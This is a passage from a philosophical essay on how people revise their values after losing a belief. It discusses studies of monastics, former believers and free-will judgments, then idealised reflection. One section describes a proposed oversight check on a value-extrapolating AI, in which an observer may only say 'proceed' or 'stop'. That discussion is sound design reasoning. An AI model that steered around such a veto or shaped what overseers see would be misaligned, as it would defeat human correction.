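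Hume expected people to lose a passion once they saw that it rested on a mistake, while Piper thought some desires would persist. Psychologists and philosophers have since gathered evidence from Buddhist monastics who deny that there is a lasting self, from people who have left a religion, and from students who read that every human decision has a cause. The researchers seldom observed people as they gave up a belief, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about first reactions.

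### Monastics who deny the self and fear losing it

Parfit thought that people who stopped believing in a separate, lasting self should mind death less, and Buddhist philosophers had long taught something similar. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this idea by surveying Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who were mostly Christian or not religious. Hindus traditionally believe that an unchanging soul passes from one life to the next, while Buddhists deny that any self lasts even from moment to moment.

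The researchers first checked whether people had taken in these teachings. They asked 520 participants how similar their personality, beliefs, values and goals would be in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Over the three questions, Americans averaged 78.7, Hindus 56.8, Bhutanese 52.1 and lay Tibetans 49.0. The 60 monastics averaged 6.1, and every one of them answered zero for five years. They were probably stating a doctrine rather than making a forecast, since a literal zero would mean that they expected to lose all their present beliefs, presumably including Buddhism.

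The monastics also most firmly rejected the idea that some core of the self never changes, averaging 1.71 on a seven-point scale of agreement, compared with 5.45 for Americans. When the researchers listed ten thoughts that might make death less frightening, 95 per cent of monastics ticked the thought that no self stays the same over time anyway. But ticking it is weak evidence that someone relies on the thought, because 67 per cent of Hindus also ticked it, though on average they believed in an unchanging core almost as strongly as Americans did.

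The monastics' doctrine should have taught them not to fear the destruction of the self, and Nichols and colleagues expected them to fear it least. The researchers asked 1,585 people to rate 31 reasons why dying in a year's time might frighten them, four of which concerned the destruction of the self. On a seven-point scale of fear, the monastics averaged 5.74 for these four reasons, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. But over the whole list, which also covered worries such as what would happen to one's family and punishment in the hereafter, the monastics scored about the same as most other groups.

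The monastics were also less generous with extra life than the other groups. The researchers asked 1,181 people to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could keep one dose of medicine that would give them another six months, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. Participants made the choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72.1 per cent kept the medicine every time, compared with 34.3 per cent of Hindus, 31.2 per cent of nonreligious Americans and 25.7 per cent of American Christians. The choice was imaginary, and the monastics may have answered more honestly than other people. They may also have thought that they would do more good with the time than a stranger would.

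The researchers suspect that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. When people remember a first kiss, it seems to have happened to them, however much they have changed since. Even the Tibetan saint Milarepa, in his autobiography, describes his overwhelming grief at finding his mother's bones as something that happened to him. Buddhists distinguish between a belief in the self that people pick up from philosophy and an inborn sense of self. Argument can remove the first, but only long meditation can remove the second, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

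This would explain why the monastics were still afraid, but not why they were more afraid than everyone else. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine had removed the monastics' belief that a self survives from one life to the next, but not their feeling that it lasts through this one. Death would then end the only self they felt they had, whereas Christians and Hindus could still expect to keep theirs. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, so the suggestion works only if they did not think of the next life as really their own.

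The survey cannot show that the doctrine caused the fear. Monastics differ from other people in how they live as well as what they believe, and people who already fear death may be more likely to enter a monastery. Studying the doctrine may also make people think about the destruction of the self more often. Most of these monastics had presumably grown up among Buddhists, so they may never have gone through the crisis of losing a belief in the self.

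The results illustrate the difference between persistence and endorsement. A feeling *persists* if someone still has it after rejecting the belief behind it. They *endorse* it if they have thought about it and are willing to let it guide them. When the researchers asked 30 senior monastic scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, they averaged only 2.23 for fear of the self's destruction. A monk who accepts that ideal would regard his own fear as a failing. Johnston, who thought personal identity could matter without a soul, might tell him the fear was reasonable all along, and the strength of the monk's fear would not settle which of them is right.

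### What stays after people leave a religion

People who leave a religion have usually changed their minds about something, though some leave for other reasons and still believe in God. In *Religious residue* (2021), Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong who were religious, formerly religious or never religious. The formerly religious fell between the other two groups on several measures, including how helpful they considered themselves.

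In a second study, 1,626 participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children. The formerly religious gave less than religious people but more than those who had never been religious. The pattern was less clear when the researchers asked for volunteers to fill in an extra survey, because religious volunteers offered more time than volunteers from the other two groups. In *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, Young (2020) points out that participants had answered questions about their religious identity beforehand, which may have reminded the formerly religious of how they used to think they should behave.

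A third study avoided that setting by using yearly surveys of 31,604 voters in New Zealand. People were much more likely to leave their religion and keep volunteering than to leave and stop volunteering. But someone who has helped at a food bank for years may keep going because they enjoy it and their friends are there. They may no longer think they have a duty to help, or they may now believe in that duty for a new reason.

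Philip Schwadel and colleagues followed a group of young Americans from adolescence into their twenties. According to Gayman's *‘Residue effect’* (2021), those who had left a religion still resembled religious people in how much they valued security, conformity and tradition, especially if they had been evangelical Protestants. They also cared more about pleasure, achievement and making their own choices than people who had never been religious. The researchers speculate that those who had left were enjoying freedoms their religion had restricted.

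In an article for The Conversation, some of the same researchers describe a related study of moral concerns. Formerly religious people again fell between the other groups in their concern for care, loyalty, authority and purity, but they cared about fairness as much as religious people did. The longer ago people had left religion, the more their morals and values resembled those of people who had never been religious.

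Nietzsche thought English unbelievers were still relying on habits from a faith they had given up, and he might have taken this fading as support. But people who leave a church also make new friends and may slowly adopt their values. The fairness result fits the idea that a value lasts better when people have other reasons for it, although one exception in one study is weak evidence.

These are also averages. A group's average could fall halfway because every member kept half of their old concern for authority, or because half the members kept all of it and the rest kept none. The averages don't show what leaving changed either, since those who left may have cared less about tradition before they left. Schwadel raised a similar question about people who had joined a religion. They valued security even more than lifelong members did, and he could not tell whether they had learned this from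 their new religion or had joined because they already wanted security.

Political views follow a different pattern. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) covers 11,017 participants in eight samples from three countries. Adults who had left religion were more liberal than religious people and, when the researchers pooled the samples, more liberal than people who had never been religious. In one sample of adolescents and young adults, leaving religion also predicted becoming more liberal over time. Some of these people may have been reacting against their church, and others may have felt free to express opinions they already held. A former believer would have to work out which was true of them before treating their new politics as what they had valued all along.

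Fear can persist even when a person sees no reason for it. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues studied 925 people for *To Hell With the Devil* (2024) and found that the formerly religious, even those who no longer believed in God, were more inclined to believe in hell and the devil than people who had never been religious. It is hard to see how anyone would reach this combination of beliefs by argument. Most former believers who still dread hell would probably be glad to lose the dread, so their dread doesn't show that they value avoiding God's punishment.

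Interviews give a better idea of how people feel at the time, although they rely on memory. The teenagers in *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* described a terror of going to hell when they first turned away from the Church, as well as mourning their lost beliefs and then gradually adapting. People in *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, who had left religious groups that demanded a lot of their members, remembered "floating in emptiness" at first. Some said they had to learn from scratch how to live in outside society.

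These people had often lost their community along with their faith. *Grieving the Living*, a study of former Jehovah's Witnesses, suggests that new relationships may help by making up for some of the social losses. If someone's despair lifts once they make friends, loneliness probably caused much of it. They may still not know what to value in a world without God, but they have less reason to trust their earlier feeling that nothing in such a world was worth valuing.

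### Blame when every decision has a cause

Studies of free will are useful because researchers can change one detail of a question and see how the answers change. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, the past completely causes everything that happens, including every decision. In Universe B, the past completely causes everything except human decisions. More than 90 per cent of the students thought Universe B was more like our own.

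The researchers asked one group whether anybody in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. They told another group about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. In this group, 72 per cent said Bill was fully responsible. When the researchers shortened the story, in case students had lost track of which universe Bill lived in, 50 per cent still said he could be fully responsible.

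The story about Bill is horrible as well as specific, so Nichols and Knobe tested whether emotion made the difference. They asked about a man who had raped a stranger and another who had cheated on his taxes. Most students said the tax cheat could not be fully responsible in Universe A, but a clear majority said the rapist could. In Universe B, most said either man could be. The students seem to have applied the rule that people are not responsible if their actions are determined, but to have stopped applying it when a crime upset them enough.

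One explanation is that anger distorts people's judgment. Nichols and Knobe describe an earlier experiment in which participants who had watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager blamed people in unrelated stories more than participants who had watched a film of abstract shapes did. Anger about the bully had nothing to do with the people in the stories, so it could not have been a good guide to how much blame they deserved.

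Another explanation is that people normally need emotion to make moral judgments. Some people whose illnesses impair their emotions give bizarre answers to moral questions. If emotion is part of how people recognise responsibility, the students may have been using their ordinary moral judgment on the rapist and only reciting a theory about the tax cheat. This explanation fits Strawson's view that people should start from resentment and gratitude, not from theories about causes.

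Nichols and Knobe thought their results fitted the first explanation better, because a question about a tax cheat is also an ordinary question about blame. But they did not consider the matter settled, and thought both explanations could be partly right. They compared judging blame to judging whether a poem is moving. People need their feelings about the poem to judge it, but if a close friend wrote it, their feelings about the friend may bias their judgment.

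De Brigard (2017), in *Responsibility and the relevance of alternative future possibilities*, says that the contrast between abstract and concrete cases appears in many cultures. He also describes a rival account by Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias, who think that people deny responsibility in a determined universe because they wrongly take determinism to mean that what a person thinks and wants makes no difference to what the person does. If so, people's answers to the abstract cases are weak evidence of whether they care about having an uncaused will.

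An experiment by De Brigard and William Brady shows that people may also express one value while answering a question about another. Participants read about Mary, a single mother who deliberately crashes into her neighbour's car, not knowing he is inside. She has a brain tumour, and a neurologist says that anyone with such a tumour would have done the same. If people find her responsible, she may spend six months in a medical facility, away from her children. When the children would have a better home with their aunt, participants rated Mary's responsibility at 5.30 out of 7. When the children would go to social services and might be worse off, the rating was 3.15. Mary's decision was the same in both versions, so participants were probably responding to what would happen to the children.

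In all these experiments, participants judged imaginary cases. In 2008, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols asked some students about their own universe instead. According to First Things' *Big Science, Little Consequence*, they told some Utah students that many eminent scientists had become convinced that the past completely causes every decision. They told others the same thing about scientists in an imaginary universe much like our own. Students who read about the imaginary universe were much more likely to agree that moral responsibility was impossible there.

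The article in First Things takes this as a sign of good sense, because people have long experience of real choices and are right not to discard it for an abstract theory. But as Roskies and Nichols noted, people also tend to believe what they want to be true, and few would want to learn that nobody is responsible for anything. Under either explanation, people may react differently to a discovery about themselves than to the same discovery about strangers. Hannah's past statements about what she would value if there were no God may therefore be a poor guide to what she values now.

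Other researchers have tried to weaken people's belief in free will and then observed how they behave. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some participants a passage arguing against free will from a book by the biologist Francis Crick, and gave others a passage on another subject from the same book. Those who read the argument were more willing to cheat on a test. Later experiments suggested that such passages also made people more aggressive and less helpful, though less keen on retribution. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) recall the worry that disproving free will would give people the ultimate excuse for behaving badly.

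Several attempts to repeat these results failed. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), which Schooler co-authored, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It found that the passages and similar materials reduced people's belief in free will and increased their belief in determinism, but found no evidence that these changes affected anything else, such as cheating or punishment.

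This makes it less likely that people's morals collapse as soon as someone argues against free will. It is weak evidence about people who have really given up the belief, because, as Nautilus' *Do We Have Free Will?* reports, the materials had only a small and temporary effect. A participant who agrees a little less with a statement about free will for half an hour has not lost a core value. The results also fit two different explanations of people's attachment to morality. People may not think that morality depends on free will, or they may think it does and behave decently out of habit.

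### Mistaken forecasts and leftover feelings

People who fear losing a belief may be wrong about how they would feel without it. Psychologists call predictions about one's own future feelings *affective forecasts*. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, young academics predicted that being refused a permanent post would make them much less happy for years. But academics who had been refused one within the past five years were not much less happy than those who had received one. People who imagine a loss tend to think only about the loss, and forget how much else will be going on in their lives and how good they are at coming to terms with bad news.

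A believer who imagines life without God could easily make the same mistake. They might picture their empty place in the pew and the prayers nobody hears, but not the dinners, work and quarrels that would go on. Losing a faith may affect more of a person's life than losing a job does. Still, the Polish teenagers' accounts of terror, mourning and then adaptation suggest that how people feel in the first few months is a poor predictor of how they will feel over the next ten years.

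However, recovery does not prove that nothing valuable was lost. People can get used to the death of someone they loved, and few conclude that the person hadn't mattered. The widow who stopped believing in an afterlife may one day be cheerful again and still think it would be good to see her husband. So if Hannah stops missing God after five years, she may have learned that she did not need him, or she may just have got used to his absence.

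Feelings can also persist after people sincerely give up the belief behind them. In experiments by the political scientist Emily Thorson, participants read an accusation against a fictional politician, followed by a correction. Even those who accepted the correction liked him less than people who had never read the accusation. If a few sentences about a stranger can have this effect, years of sermons could well leave Hannah uneasy about working on the Sabbath. Her unease would not show that she still believed in God, or that she valued the Sabbath for its own sake.

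Indifference can mislead in the same way. Like Yudkowsky's person who pictures moving particles and feels no warmth, someone who has just accepted that love depends on brain cells may feel indifferent to love for a while and wrongly conclude that they no longer value it. Despair and guilt get more attention because they hurt, but a person who feels nothing has just as much reason to wait before deciding what they value.

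### What a strong reaction can reveal

People still have reason to heed their first reactions, because they may discover a core value only when something threatens it. A man might say for years that he goes to church for the music, then lose his faith and find that concerts don't make up for the loss. His distress is good evidence that he cared about more than the music. He might have missed that evidence if he had waited until he was calm to ask himself what he had lost.

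The monastics' fear can also count as evidence of this kind. They had officially given up the self, but most of them kept the medicine, and a sceptic could say that this choice shows what they really valued. It does show that they still cared about their own survival. But people can be strongly attached to something without thinking that they ought to be, as many smokers are to cigarettes.

The comparison with the poem suggests that people can tell a revealing reaction from a misleading one by asking what the feeling is about and whether it changes when that thing changes. Suppose Hannah feels wretched after skipping a visit to her neighbour. If she feels better on hearing that the neighbour had company that day, she was probably worried about the neighbour. If she still feels wretched, and feels the same after working on a Sabbath when nobody needed her, the feeling is more likely left over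 from her old belief that God was watching. She may need to repeat the comparison on several days, because she could have just been tired.

Even then, she would know only what she cares about, and would still have to decide whether to keep caring about it. Nichols and Knobe gave 19 students a similar decision. They explained that people tend to say both that nobody in Universe A can be responsible and that Bill is responsible for killing his family, that these answers contradict each other, and asked the students which one to keep. This comes closer to measuring endorsement than their other experiments, because the students knew about the conflict and had to take a side. Ten chose the general principle and nine chose to keep blaming Bill.

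## Does reflection lead to one answer, and why should anyone accept it?

The students split almost evenly, ten against nine, and more facts about Universe A would not have helped them, because they already knew everything relevant about it. A defender of idealised reflection would say they needed more time, more arguments and a better understanding of why Bill's crime upset them. Hannah might hope for the same kind of help, since she doesn't trust her feelings yet and would like to defer to the person she would be if she knew everything and had thought it all through. But that only helps if there is one such person, with one set of values, and if Hannah has a reason to accept those values as her own, and philosophers have doubted both conditions.

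### Can one mind know all the lives it might lead?

Railton's Lonnie-Plus only had to compare milk with clear fluids. A fully informed Hannah would have to compare whole lives, including one in which she goes back to church and one in which she moves abroad to nurse strangers. Between 1988 and 1995, J. David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each argued that nobody could have all the information this requires. Sobel (2009) recalls in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that they assumed an ideal adviser needs what Henry Sidgwick had called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", and that they could not see how anyone could have one for every possible life.

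In Velleman's version of the argument, the effect of a fact depends on how someone presents it. Hannah might read that old people who live alone have very few conversations in a week, or watch a film of her neighbour getting up to look whenever a car stops outside. Both are accurate, but the film would probably affect her more. If she has seen the film but only read statistics about strangers overseas, she will favour the neighbour. Brandt wanted people to picture the facts vividly, but there are many vivid ways to picture any fact, and each might leave Hannah wanting something slightly different.

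She could try to see every fact in every way, but she would still have to see them in some order. A better reply is that the differences should shrink as she sees more, just as one clever photograph influences people less after they have seen a hundred others of the same place. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has been able to observe the minds it describes.

Sobel argued that some experiences rule out others. His example is that someone who has lived through many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, a woman who has never doubted her faith prays with a certainty that a fully informed Hannah could not share. To find out what that certainty is like, Hannah would have to forget what made her better informed.

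Perhaps she could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But a first kiss remembered alongside ten thousand others may not seem much like a first kiss. She could perhaps compare only two lives at a time, but preferences between pairs can form a circle. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters can produce such circles by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. If someone pointed out the circle and asked the person again, the new answer might depend on how it was explained, which is Velleman's problem again.

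These arguments count more strongly against a complete ranking of lives than against ordinary corrections. Lonnie didn't need a perfect forecast to learn that milk would make him worse, and Hannah doesn't need one to learn that her brother misses her.

Rosati's worry applies even if a fully informed Hannah could exist. So much knowledge would change her greatly, and it isn't clear why she should then speak for the present Hannah. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself, called galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, computing something he can't explain to an ordinary human. He says it is a bit like happiness, but he doesn't think it is conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him this would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith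 knows he would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone mad.

Railton and Smith have a partial answer, because their adviser must consider what would be best for the actual person in their actual circumstances. Galaxy Joe can't recommend the machines just because he would enjoy them. But he might still judge by his own standards that an ordinary human life was hardly worth living. An Arbital reader discussing this objection suggested giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the original person could acquire with enough time and resources. Such an adviser would think the person was misinformed, but not that their life was hopeless.

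This makes the adviser easier to trust. Hannah would probably listen to a woman who was much like her but had spent another twenty years reading, travelling and talking to people. But this woman might make mistakes that a cleverer adviser would notice, and the theory does not specify how much cleverer than Hannah her adviser should be.

### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

People who base value on attitudes have a good reason to idealise those attitudes in some way. As *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out, if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken about right and wrong, and reflection would be pointless. Hannah would have been right to ignore her brother as long as she approved of doing so.

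Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, grants that idealised attitudes give more believable results, but asks what entitles people who think that attitudes create value to discount the attitudes they actually have. He compares this to reading a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to change the battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right, and there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, people who believe in values that are independent of desire have a reason to consult calm, well-informed judges, who are more likely to detect those values. People who think desires create value can't give that reason. If they prefer informed desires only because the results look better, they seem to be judging the results by some other standard.

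A defender could point out that people trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent values that knowledge helps them detect. But he concedes that his argument does not defeat people who openly want to revise the ordinary idea of value while keeping as much of it as they can. This concession matters because Brandt, Lewis and Railton all had something like this revision in mind, as does a former believer who wants to keep using the word "good".

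Sobel offers a reason for idealising that doesn't depend on revising anything. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, you would have them clear their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and change the order in case the first flavour mixed with the taste of toothpaste. These precautions ensure that the taster responds to the ice cream itself, and you could take them without any opinion about which flavour should win.

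Sobel thinks information does the same for desires. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they would be miserable together. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have. He concludes that informed desires are more truly desires for their objects, so anyone who thinks desires create value has a reason to give informed ones more weight.

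Enoch also argued that attitude-based theories appeal to people because they connect what is good for people with people as they actually are, and that idealising those attitudes weakens the connection. Sobel replied that a desire formed on advice need not be alien to the person who has it, as when someone asks locals about restaurants. Enoch disputed this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

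Sobel's reason applies well to discarded concepts. Hannah was devoted to a God who turned out not to exist, so her devotion was not a desire for anything she could have. However, the reason supports only some of the usual conditions for idealised reflection. It supports requiring accurate information and a good imagination, but not obviously calmness or self-control, since a frightened patient may know exactly what an operation would be like and still refuse it. If the patient's calmer self should decide, that must be for some other reason.

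Sobel also says that the reason loses its force to the extent that nobody can provide a perfect forecast, and he was among those who had doubted that anybody could. A defender can settle for a *better* forecast. That would give Hannah a reason to trust her informed desires over her uninformed ones, but it would not help if two equally well-informed versions of her wanted different things.

### Who chooses the way of reflecting?

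Carlsmith considers what could make one way of reflecting the right one. The most attractive answer is that the person reflecting should have all the facts, because they would then be missing no information about the world. However, people who think value depends on attitudes usually agree with Hume that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want. If they are right, someone who wants revenge and wishes they didn't would still have to decide which desire to side with, even if they knew all the facts.

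Even collecting the facts can be risky. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors in logic but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to them would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. A rule against methods that could persuade people of anything at all, such as hypnosis, would not exclude the novel, which persuades people only of egoism. The rule might also exclude ordinary affection for a home town, since people would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

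Hannah could rely on her present views about how to reflect. She trusts long conversations and distrusts conclusions she reaches after three nights without sleep. But she may be as divided about methods as she is about duties, torn between going on a silent retreat and taking a philosophy course. It is also not obvious that her views about methods should always take priority over her other views. If she learned that her favourite method would leave her indifferent to her brother, she could reasonably take that as a reason to distrust the method.

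Hannah could also use the method she would choose after reflecting. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. It also isn't enough that using a method would lead her to endorse it. If someone brainwashed Hannah into wanting only paperclips, she would be grateful for the brainwashing because it had taught her to appreciate paperclips.

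Carlsmith also considers adding checks. Ten copies of a person might think for a thousand years, taking no step unless another ten copies would endorse it after a thousand years of their own. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. The checking has to stop somewhere, so nobody will have checked the last step. This is a problem only if different sensible methods would lead to different values.

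### Two orders of reflection

In ordinary life, people's values often depend on what happens to them first. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets a woman called Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, and takes up the Stoics because she loves them. With a different partner, they might have ended up with different values. People who reflected for long enough might overcome such accidents, but it is easy to imagine a case in which they would not.

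Suppose that after losing her faith, Hannah is equally convinced that she should spend her time where it does the most good and that she should look after her neighbour. A charity that treats sick children abroad needs volunteers, and the neighbour has become seriously ill. Hannah promises a year to each, and can do them in either order. She will also read the best arguments for helping whoever needs it most and for loyalty to the people one knows.

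If she starts with the charity, she reads the arguments for helping whoever needs it most while she is answering letters from parents. She learns to treat her stronger feelings for people nearby as a bias, much like her old guilt about the Sabbath. The next year she nurses her neighbour and grows fond of her, but she discounts the fondness and often thinks about the children. The arguments for loyalty seem to her like clever excuses. After that year, she goes back to the charity.

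If she starts with her neighbour, she reads the arguments for loyalty while the two of them are becoming close. She comes to believe that what people owe each other depends mostly on what they have shared. The next year she answers the same letters and finds them just as moving. But she thinks any principle that would have required her to leave her friend must be wrong. She gives the charity some money and goes home to the neighbour.

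After two years, both Hannahs know the same facts, have done the same work and have read the same arguments, and nobody has deceived them. Each is content with her values and can explain where the other went wrong, which one puts down to sentimentality and the other to coldness. Both sets of values are therefore stable, and nothing in the definition of idealised reflection favours either.

Someone who expects people to converge could say that the two Hannahs have not finished reflecting. If they met, each might admit that the order of events had influenced her and become less sure of herself, which could well lead to a compromise. But learning that a different order would have given her different values does not tell either Hannah which order was better. Neither can try the other order, for the reason Sobel gave about first kisses. Having worked for the charity, Hannah can't nurse her neighbour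 again as someone who never has.

The example is invented, so it shows only that reflection *could* lead to different values, not that it often does. The surveys of people who have left a religion don't show how often this happens either, because they don't separate the effects of reflection from the influence of new friends and acquaintances.

The two Hannahs also agree about a great deal. Both keep their promises, and both would telephone their brother. Carlsmith expects the same of his own possible selves, hardly any of whom would devote their lives to eating bricks. This suggests a way to use reflection without assuming that it has a single result. Let R be the set of people Hannah could become by reflecting in ways she has no good reason to distrust. Then

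x is better than y for Hannah if every member of R ranks x above y.

By this rule, telephoning her brother is better than continuing the silence. The rule does not rank the charity against the neighbour, because members of R disagree. Somebody still has to decide who belongs in R, but wrongly including someone is fairly harmless, because their disagreement can remove a ranking but never reverse one. So Hannah can include the doubtful cases and see which rankings remain. She can't include everyone, however, because that would include the version of herself who wants only paperclips, and hardly any rankings would remain.

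### Whether a choice remains

Carlsmith thinks that where reflection runs out, people have to choose. He imagines someone who believes that a thing is good if they would believe it good with full information. Once they have full information, they ask whether pleasure is good. According to their theory, the answer is whatever they now believe, but they have no belief yet because they were relying on the theory for the answer.

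Carlsmith therefore treats his idealised selves as advisers whom he may ignore. One of his friends was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of Harry Potter. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. He admits that he cannot fully explain how a choice like this can avoid being arbitrary, but he notes that it differs from picking between two identical things because the person choosing is not indifferent.

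If people may reject the conclusions they would reach by reflecting, why should they reflect at all? In another essay, on why people who deny moral truths should do ethics, Carlsmith considers the policy of doing whatever seems reasonable in each case and ignoring contradictions. One objection is that slaveholders could have appealed to the same policy. He replies that people who deny moral truths must first explain in what sense the slaveholders' policy was mistaken. He is also not satisfied with the answer that some people happen to like consistency, because that would make it a hobby like collecting stamps, while philosophers treat it as a requirement.

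Hannah has a more practical reason to reflect. If she left the charity to help her neighbour whenever she felt sorry for the woman, and went back whenever a letter arrived, she might be of little use to either. Carlsmith doubts that arguments about self-defeating choices are enough to justify ethics as philosophers practise it, and this one does not settle whom Hannah should help. But she can also learn things she wants to know through reflection, such as whether she stopped speaking to her brother out of jealousy.

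The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta defends a much more radical position, which he calls practical nihilism. Unlike the error theorists, he uses the name to mean that there are no right or wrong answers to questions about what to do, who to be or what to value, and that all ways of living are on a par.

Part of his case is that the answers depend on which concepts people use to ask the questions, and that no concepts are the right ones. Suppose we decide what to do by looking for reasons, while another community looks for what Dasgupta calls "schmeasons", which often recommend something else. If we say that there is more reason to follow reasons, they can reply that there is more schmeason to follow schmeasons, and each side has only shown that its concept supports itself. On this view, the two Hannahs are on a par, but a third Hannah who never forgives her brother is on a par with them too.

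Dasgupta may be right that nothing outside people's concerns favours one way of living. But Hannah already misses her brother, and learning that nothing outside her concerns favours affection over spite would give her no reason to choose spite. People can also fail by their own standards. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy and doesn't know that Doggo is a robot with no feelings. When Alfred gives up an afternoon to take Doggo to the park, he doesn't get what he wanted, whatever concepts other people use.

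Dasgupta could ask why a person's own standards should have any special authority. If authority means binding people regardless of what they care about, a person's own standards have none. Hannah once believed that God's law had that kind of authority. If she wants it back, she won't find it in her own standards, but she doesn't need it to decide whether to pick up the telephone.

### Looking at the result and recoiling

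Hannah might want to see where a way of reflecting leads before she commits to it. Yudkowsky suggested a similar precaution for a machine that works out what people would want. One person would look ahead at the result and reject it if it was horrifying.

Arbital also suggests that this person should be able to answer only "proceed" or "stop", and that the programmers should learn nothing more if the answer is "stop". The volunteer might even sit in a room with explosives that go off in that case. This is meant to let someone notice a fault in the machine without letting the programmers look at the result and adjust it. Programmers who could do so would be tempted to remove whatever they disliked, and would end up with the opinions they had started with.

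Yudkowsky's ancient Greeks, who love a glorious death in battle, illustrate both dangers. If they build such a machine and look at the result, they are horrified by the lack of glorious deaths and stop it. If they refuse to look on principle, the machine may have a flaw that turns their world into paperclips. The paperclips would horrify them too, so they can't tell from their horror whether the machine has failed or has worked and reached a conclusion they dislike.

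Most people today would say that the Greeks were wrong to stop the peaceful future, but this judgement relies on modern values. Whether they were wrong by their own standards depends on why they loved glory. One father might admire death in battle because he thinks the gods reward it and has never imagined a city that was safe without it. If he would rather have his sons alive once he knew better, he is mistaken by his own standards to recoil from the peaceful future. Another father might already know better and still despise a long, quiet life, however much he thought about it. People who think values depend on attitudes can oppose him, but they can't say that he has misunderstood what he values unless they share Smith's hope that all rational people would agree.

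Hannah doesn't have to limit herself to one word, because she is only deciding about her own life. If she saw her future self working cheerfully on the Sabbath, she might be shocked at first, but she could ask why, and might feel better on learning that the woman rests on other days and has dinner with her brother every week. If she saw a future self who laughed at her neighbour's suffering, an explanation probably wouldn't help. She would have good reason to ask how she had become such a person, and whether somebody had frightened or exhausted her along the way.

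Recoiling from something is less informative when people can't understand it. Carlsmith has no idea whether to be horrified by galaxy Joe's machines. He could ask to become galaxy Joe in small steps, each of which he could explain to his previous self. But a long series of small steps, each acceptable when he took it, could still end somewhere he would now reject.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people have most to gain from reflection where they are unsure of their values, and most to lose where they are already sure. Hannah could apply this by letting reflection decide what she does about the Sabbath, while refusing to trust any process that would make her enjoy cruelty. This seems reasonable, although the Greeks were just as sure about glory. Unlike them, she can point to what cruelty does to its victims, but that counts as a reason only if she already cares about the victims.

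## What philosophical help can do, and how it differs from manipulation

Hannah has been working all this out alone, but most people who lose an important belief talk to somebody about it, such as a friend, a therapist, a teacher or a chatbot. Suppose Hannah tells a friend that nothing she does matters if there is no God. The friend asks whether her neighbour is any less lonely than she was last week. Hannah hadn't looked at it that way, and she goes on visiting. Her friend gave her no new information, only a question that made her notice a possibility she had missed. The argument that people in her position may need this kind of help has five steps:

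1. A discovery about what exists does not, by itself, tell a person what to value.
2. A person's first reaction to the discovery is a judgement about what to value, and they make it while they are still confused.
3. The confusion could end in several ways, and the person would be content with any of them afterwards.
4. People in this state often notice only two possibilities, which are to despair or to deny the discovery.
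5. So someone who offers them a distinction or an argument can change where they end up, and may change it for the better.

The first step follows Hume, but it fails when the lost belief was only about a means, as it would be if Hannah had obeyed God purely for other people's welfare. Even then, she might need a friend to help her see that this was her aim.

The second step is true of many reactions, but some distress shows what a person really values, like that of the man who thought he went to church for the music. A helper who treats all distress as confusion could talk a widow out of her grief even though she fully understands her situation.

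Arbital defends the third step by describing agents who are each consistent but unmoved by one another's arguments. Michael Smith would resist this step because he hopes that fully rational people would all come to want the same things. If he is right, a good helper only gets Hannah sooner to the values she would have reached anyway, but if he is wrong, the helper partly decides which values she ends up with, just as the order of her two years of volunteering did. Both good help and the harm a bad helper can do therefore matter most if the third step is true.

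The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, because nobody has counted how many people see only despair and denial. The Polish teenagers who left the Church mostly adapted in time, and the academics who were refused permanent posts were less unhappy than they had expected. These findings don't show that people choose well unaided, since a person can feel better by forgetting about something they would have wanted to keep. In the discussion of *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, one reader asked for examples of people who had come through such a crisis successfully, and another asked what "successfully" meant. People who adapted without any help are also hard to find, because those who recover have usually had friends to talk to. The argument seems good enough to justify helping people who are stuck and want help, but it gives much less reason to interfere with people who are getting on with their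 lives.

### Epicurus on the gods and death

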